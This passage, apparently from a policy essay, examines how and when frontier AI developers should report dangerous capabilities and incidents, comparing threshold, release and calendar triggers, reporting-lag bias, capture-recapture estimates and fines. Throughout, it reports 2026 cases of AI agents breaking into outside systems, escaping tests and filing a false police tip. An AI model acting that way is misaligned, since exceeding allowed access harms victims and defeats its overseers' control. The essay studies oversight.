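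The table uses these dates to compare the designs on a single case, counting from the evening of 6 August, when OpenAI says it reached its first conclusion.

| What triggers the report | When outsiders would have heard | Days after 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't rule out the threshold | 7 August | 1 |
| The developer concludes that the model meets the threshold | 1 September | 26 |
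| Release | 3 September | 28 |
| The end of the quarter | 30 September | 55 |
| The start of internal use | Probably before the August tests, with a forecast in place of results | – |

In this case, the standard of proof mattered more than the choice between a threshold and a release. OpenAI spoke when it could not rule out the danger, which gave outsiders 25 more days than if it had waited for the designation. Software companies could use that time to repair known flaws and prepare for more attacks. OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, so not every attacker gained them on 3 September.

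A developer could abuse the lower standard by saying about every model that it can't rule out the worst, and readers would then learn nothing from the statement. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level called High, so the statement about Astra did distinguish it from them.

These dates don't show when Astra acquired the ability. According to OpenAI, the evaluations that led to its first conclusion took place in the days before 7 August. An earlier version of the model might have passed the same tests, or an earlier test might have given a result that staff considered too weak to act on. In August, Astra could therefore have had the ability for a few days or a few months.

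A reporting rule could narrow down when a model gained an ability by requiring developers to give the dates of the first test that suggested the ability and the last comparable test before it that did not. If the earlier test was on 5 July and the later one on 5 August, readers would know that the ability probably appeared between those dates. They would also learn if the developer had run no earlier test.

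### Reports on a fixed calendar

SB 53 contains a calendar rule, which requires a report every few months whatever has happened. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default interval is three months, but the clause that Kodama and Chen quote lets a developer set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The public does not receive these summaries directly.

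The word "any" is a weakness, because a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly provides the minimum standard of assessment that Arnold and Llerena want, since developers must plan how they will manage risks from internal use and face fines of up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can promise very little.

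Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws restrict what officials may do with the information. If a summary showed a surprising advance in hacking, the federal agencies best placed to respond might not see it.

Anthropic's safety policy provides for periodic risk reports, and the company issued two for 2026, in February and August. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on AI that automates AI research. The report was on time, but on its evidence alone METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they use its models, and look for earlier signs of progress than such surveys provide.

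The outside reviews also took time, appearing roughly two to three months after the reports. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, and its reviews of two parts of the August report on 20 October and 5 November.

### The argument for a calendar

METR is among those who favour periodic reports over reports tied to release. As Arnold and Llerena summarise the argument, a regular report saves work and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. The rush can be severe. The EU Code recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before its release. An evaluator who started on the Monday after OpenAI's first statement about Astra would have had 19, counting release day. (Some evaluators may of course have started earlier.)

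Reporting on a fixed schedule also suits risks that belong to a company more than to any one model. In a plan for 2026, METR (2025) proposed periodic assessments of each AI company's risk of losing control of its systems. These assessments can cover unreleased models, how staff use them and the company's monitoring, which a report on a single product might omit. A missing periodic report is also informative, as when a company files its accounts late.

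The strongest reply is that models can change a lot between two reports. Suppose capability, measured for instance by the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every four months. A report *t* months old then describes 2^(−*t*/4) of the present level, which is about 60% after three months. The table assumes that each report is up to date when it appears, and shows how much of the present level the latest report describes, on average and just before the next one arrives.

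| Report every | Doubling every 4 months: average | Just before the next report | Doubling every 2 months: average | Just before the next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 84% | 85% | 71% |
| 3 months | 78% | 59% | 62% | 35% |
| 6 months | 62% | 35% | 42% | 13% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because a report takes time to write. If the information in a quarterly report is already a month old when it is published, the report's share falls to 50% before the next one, even at the slower rate of progress.

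A developer could allow for this by building safeguards for a stronger model than the one it last described. With quarterly reports and a four-month doubling time, the safeguards would need to work for a model about 1.7 times as capable. This precaution is reasonable when progress is steady, but the safeguards would be inadequate after a sudden jump in capability.

Mythos Preview was such a jump. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the model's restricted release to April 2026 and mentions its reported ability to find thousands of software flaws without human direction. Anthropic used the model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so its staff must have had it by about the middle of March. A reader who relied only on the periodic reports of February and August would have learned of it about five months after that, much later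 than outsiders did from the announcement.

Developers can also game a fixed reporting schedule. A developer that knows its reporting date can schedule its most worrying tests for the week after, and then has a quarter before it must report the results. It could also set a longer interval, if the law lets it choose one, or resubmit an old assessment with a new date.

### Reports before training or internal use

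Developers can report a model as early as the planning stage, before training begins. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required them to tell the US government about planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The arrangements that replaced it are voluntary and apply later in a model's development. According to CSIS, an order of June 2026 lets companies give the government access to their models before deployment, and a federal testing centre has such agreements with five developers. Government specialists may therefore know about an ability before release, while the public and the owners of vulnerable systems don't.

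Maheshwari and colleagues would require a report slightly later, whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would have to argue that the model is safe to use. METR similarly recommends that companies test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely in-house, and that they forecast the dangerous abilities of future models.

A report before training can contain only a plan and a forecast, and a cautious developer could make the forecast so broad that no result would contradict it. A regulator could discourage this by asking for probabilities and scoring them after the tests. A report at the start of internal use can include test results, but the developer may put it off by claiming that the model is still in testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so the duty to report would have to cover tests in which a model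 can run software, as well as everyday use by staff.

Early publication also has drawbacks, because thieves learn which model is worth stealing and rivals learn what to expect. METR acknowledges that secrecy offers some protection, and says that responsible disclosure does not require announcing an ability immediately. A company can first report the most sensitive details confidentially to a regulator, as Maheshwari and colleagues suggest for information about threats from a company's own staff.

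### A calendar with early notices

A regulator can keep the advantages of a fixed reporting schedule and answer the main objection to it by also requiring a short notice for large changes. Suppose developers report quarterly, but must also send a one-page notice when their most capable model tests 25% above the last reported level. Notices would fall due about every 39 days if capability doubles every four months, and about every 20 days if it doubles every two months. Unlike a fixed schedule alone, this makes reporting more frequent when progress is faster.

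With continuous testing and immediate notices, the capability level in the latest report would never be less than 80% of the current level. With monthly tests and a four-month doubling time, it could fall to about 67%, which is still better than the 59% under a quarterly schedule alone. The difference grows when progress accelerates.

Some dangers can't be measured on a scale where a 25% gain is meaningful. For these, the notice could be due when a result would change a conclusion in the last report, or when the developer can no longer rule out that the model has crossed a threshold it had previously ruled out. Neither trigger requires proof that the model has crossed the threshold, so a developer could not use further testing as a reason to delay the notice for weeks. The quarterly report would give the details, including tests that found nothing.

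The rule would have to cover unreleased models and set a minimum frequency of testing. The EU Code calls for outside evaluation of each new frontier model, with some exceptions, and then at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. If abilities double every four months, the level measured six months ago is only about 35% of the present level. The developer's own tests would therefore need to be much more frequent, probably monthly for abilities such as hacking that have recently changed quickly.

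## Checking that reports arrive on time and say enough

A 72-hour legal deadline for reporting incidents means little unless someone checks when the incidents happened and when developers noticed and reported them.

### What to measure

The on-time share is the number of reports that met the deadline divided by the number of known incidents whose deadline has passed. The incident count should include incidents that became known by means other than a developer's report. Otherwise a developer could score 100% by reporting one easy case promptly and hiding the rest.

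Reporting lags need separate figures for the time from occurrence to detection, which shows how well a developer monitors its systems, and the time from detection to report, which shows how quickly it tells others. The median describes an ordinary case and the longest lag describes the worst one. A single incident that took two years to surface can raise the average enough to hide an improvement in all the others.

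The share of incidents that outsiders revealed first is the most direct evidence that developers are staying silent. The share of reports that the developer later corrected should count only corrections that matter to readers, such as a new victim or a different cause. To measure the share of reports that led to action, the regulator has to ask recipients what they did. If most did nothing, the reports may have been trivial or too late, and the recipients can say which.

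Six incidents of 2026 show how much the starting point matters.

| Incident | Occurrence to publication | Detection to publication | First made public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10 days | 2 days | Hugging Face, which did not yet know whose agents they were |
| Anthropic's April break-in | 13 to 17 weeks | about 6 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | 15 weeks | at least 11 weeks | Outside researchers |
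| Gemini's break-ins | 16 to 20 weeks | about 7 weeks | Google, after a newspaper enquired |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 14 weeks | about 6 weeks | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 12 weeks | 11 days | Anthropic |

The median lag is about 14 weeks from occurrence and about four weeks from detection, so in these cases better monitoring would have saved more time than faster reporting. Outsiders were first in three of the six cases, or four if Google's reply to a newspaper counts. These are among the year's best-known incidents, so they may not be typical.

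### Why recent reporting looks prompt

Lags calculated from the reports received so far make reporting in the latest months look faster than it is, because the slow reports have not arrived yet. Suppose ten incidents happen on the first day of every month, and the developer always reports four of them after 10 days, three after 50 days and three after 140 days. On 30 June, an observer sees the following.

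| Month of incident | Reports received | Average lag | Share within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 61 days | 40% |
| February | 10 | 61 days | 40% |
| March | 7 | 27 days | 57% |
| April | 7 | 27 days | 57% |
| May | 7 | 27 days | 57% |
| June | 4 | 10 days | 100% |

Because of reporting-lag bias, incidents seem to have fallen by more than half and reporting seems to have become perfect, although nothing has changed. The simplest remedy is to count only the reports that arrived within the same number of days after the incidents in each month. For every month, four reports had arrived within 29 days, so the trend is flat.

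An observer who can't wait for the late reports can divide June's four reports by the 40% that normally arrive within a month, which gives the correct total of ten. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI incidents. The estimate goes wrong when the developer changes how quickly it reports. If the developer started to report seven of the ten incidents within 10 days, the same calculation would give 17.5, and faster reporting would look like a surge in incidents.

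The bias can be large. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents involving automated vehicles in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A drop in incidents over the last six months of such a list is therefore weak evidence of improved safety.

### Why more reports can be good news

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one year and notices 20 of them. The next year it has 60 incidents but, with better monitoring, notices 30. Its reports rise by 50% while its incidents fall by 40%. If a regulator punished that rise, it would discourage developers from looking for incidents.

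Growth in use can also raise the count. Crash analysts correct for this by dividing crashes by miles driven, and an AI regulator could divide incidents by the number of test runs searched. This doesn't correct for better detection, so the developer could also run its new monitoring tools on a random sample of the previous year's records. If the tools find incidents equally often in the old and new records, the rise in reports came from the tools.

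### Late reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes medical device reports with dates that researchers can compare. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date a manufacturer learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report. The study covered 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

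| Time to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Among reports with valid dates, 16% were late. BMJ Group's summary says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but more than half of those had no usable date and may or may not have been late. A regulator can prevent this uncertainty by rejecting any report that lacks a date.

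Two thirds of the late reports were more than six months old, so companies needing another week to check their facts can't explain most of the lateness. Three of the 3,028 manufacturers, with 13 devices between them, accounted for more than half of the late reports. Industry-wide figures can therefore hide a problem at a few firms, which is a reason to name each developer and publish the share of its reports that were on time.

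We can't assume that companies always report the most serious events fastest. Reports on high-risk devices were late 22.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for low-risk ones. But only about 7% of reports of deaths were late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* describes a 2015 study in which drug companies missed the FDA's 15-day limit for almost one in ten serious and unexpected events, and missed it more often when the patient had died.

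The device study can't show why reports were late. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) gives two possible reasons from the study, that manufacturers withheld reports or that they needed time to verify events. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, one manufacturer said its late reports came from a review of two million old service records. If so, a company that searched its old records got one of the worst scores in the study. Regulators should list incidents found in such searches separately, as they would have to do with Anthropic's break-ins of 2026.

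The study also covers only events that manufacturers eventually reported. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* cites an estimate that in 1996 as few as 0.5% of device errors reached the authorities. If most events never enter the database, regulators may miss them even when a high share of reports arrive on time.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance. Companies at first had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it, but an amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline to five days. The amendment also ended the reporting of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because the car was towed, and set a damage threshold of $1,000 for reporting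 minor crashes of automated vehicles.

A report sent four days after the company learned of a serious crash was late in May 2025 but on time in July. The share of reports that arrive on time could therefore rise even if no company reports faster. The number of reported driver-assistance crashes could also fall even if cars are no safer, because some crashes no longer have to be reported. An analyst with exact dates can still compare the two periods by counting the reports that arrived within one day in each, and leaving out the older crashes that would not qualify under the new rules. A regulator that changes its deadline for AI incidents should publish its figures under both the old and new rules for at least a year.

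Dates also help a regulator find late reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA could identify the delays only because each report gave both the crash date and the submission date.

Abraham and colleagues compared the media-based AI Incident Database with California's compulsory collision reports, which they treat as the more reliable record. The database had no automated-vehicle incidents in 57% of the months from July 2014 to February 2025, although companies filed hundreds of collision reports in California over that period. Journalists had little reason to write about minor collisions. The comparison was possible because California law requires companies to report their collisions and the miles they drive.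 No public record covers AI agents nearly as thoroughly.

### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

With two lists of incidents from separate sources, a regulator can estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists count fish this way: they mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. If the first list has *n*₁ incidents, the second has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

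*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Suppose developers report 40 incidents. Victims, researchers and journalists find 25, of which 20, or 80%, are also on the developers' list. If the developers reported 80% of all incidents, the total is 50. The two lists together contain 45 different incidents, so about five are on neither list.

The formula assumes that an incident's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other, which is doubtful for AI incidents. A break-in by an agent at a well-known company is likely to be on both lists, and an agent's misbehavior in a private test may be on neither.

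Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 visible to outsiders and 50 hidden. Developers report 80% of the visible ones and 20% of the hidden ones, or 50 in total. Outsiders find 60% of the visible ones, or 30, and none of the hidden ones. If the two sources work independently on the visible incidents, 24 appear on both lists, and the formula estimates a total of about 62. That estimate misses most of the hidden incidents, which are the ones a regulator most wants to know about.

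An incident's presence on one list can also affect whether it appears on the other. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins after a newspaper enquired, which puts one incident on both lists and lowers the estimate. Journalists may ignore an incident once the developer has published it, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. When there are few incidents, one doubtful match can change the estimate substantially. Lists of six and four incidents with two in common imply a total of 12, but if one of those matches is wrong, the estimate doubles to 24.

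A regulator can avoid much of this by making the second list itself. It could draw test runs at random from a developer's logs and have an outside team search them without seeing the developer's findings. Random selection makes hidden incidents as likely to be inspected as well-known ones. The outside team might still miss the kinds of incident the developer missed, especially if both use the same monitoring model, so the estimate would still be somewhat low.

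### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission's experience in 2026 shows that a regulator may know little even when companies report incidents. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

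In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced that the Office had sent both companies requests for information about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient. The requests may be older than the announcement, since a legal note on Mondaq dates the Office's first formal requests, on the same subjects, to 29 August.

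The Commission's further questions on 6 November best indicate what the accounts lacked. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

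The Commission was still asking for a basic count 98 days after it confirmed the first briefings. A standard form with fields for the model, the place and the repair would have answered most of its July questions about incidents the companies had already found.

The legal basis is also in dispute. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover the summer's break-ins. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

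Both positions have some merit. The exemption would make little sense if a developer lost it whenever a test went wrong in a minor way. But its purpose is presumably to let companies experiment without endangering outsiders, and an agent inside another company's servers can endanger them. Hardwareluxx notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although nobody planned for these tests to take place in such conditions. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model already on sale in Europe, even if the developer was testing that model again.

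If the Act does not cover escapes from tests, the companies' reports were voluntary and had no legal deadline, so no one can measure whether they were on time.

By early December the Commission had found no breach. Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. Even so, the Commission is better placed than most governments. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

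### Fines for lateness and leniency for early reports

Developers that ignore or mislead the AI Office face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* puts 3% at just under €400 million for OpenAI, based on 2025 figures. It also reports that proceedings usually take months or years, and that an EU official admitted Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement.

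A fine deters silence only if the regulator is likely to discover the incident. Suppose publishing an incident would cost a developer €3 million in lost business, and there is a 30% chance that it will come out anyway. Without a fine, reporting costs €3 million and silence costs an expected €0.9 million. The fine for concealment must exceed €7 million for reporting to be cheaper.

Once the deadline has passed, a large fine for lateness can discourage a developer from reporting at all. If a late report is certain to bring a fine of €10 million, coming forward costs €13 million in total, and the developer will stay silent unless the fine for concealment exceeds about €40 million. If the fine for a late report that the developer volunteers is only €1 million, the fine for concealment needs to exceed only about €10 million. Leniency therefore reduces the need for very large fines or much better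 detection.

There is some evidence that penalties help. Earlier studies of share prices and filings found that listed companies facing a higher risk of lawsuits withhold less bad news. But the FDA's deadline is also legally binding, and at least 600,000 device reports missed it. According to MedTech Dive, Everhart and colleagues suggest that more active enforcement could deter late reports, although they did not test this.

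A regulator that can stop a developer's tests may have a stronger penalty than most fines, as the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, suggests. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash. The suspension probably cost the company far more than the $1.5 million it later agreed to pay NHTSA and the $500,000 it agreed to pay to settle a criminal charge over a false report.

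Leniency has worked well where outsiders would otherwise hear little, as in NASA's reporting programme for pilots. But the number of reports the programme receives doesn't show how many of them pilots would have sent without the waiver of penalties.

In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that cartel discoveries rose after the change and then fell below their earlier level, which suggests that the policy first exposed cartels and then discouraged new ones.

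Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. A developer that alone knows about an incident has no such fear. But in many of the break-ins of 2026, a contractor or a victim also held evidence, and a law that rewarded the first party to report would create a similar race.

Leniency for late reports needs a cutoff, or developers will wait to see whether anyone notices the incident. The regulator could offer leniency until a victim, a journalist or the regulator first asks about the incident, on condition that the developer has already warned everyone affected. It should cover only the lateness of the report, so a developer that connected a hacking test to the internet by mistake would still be liable for the damage, however quickly it reported the incident.
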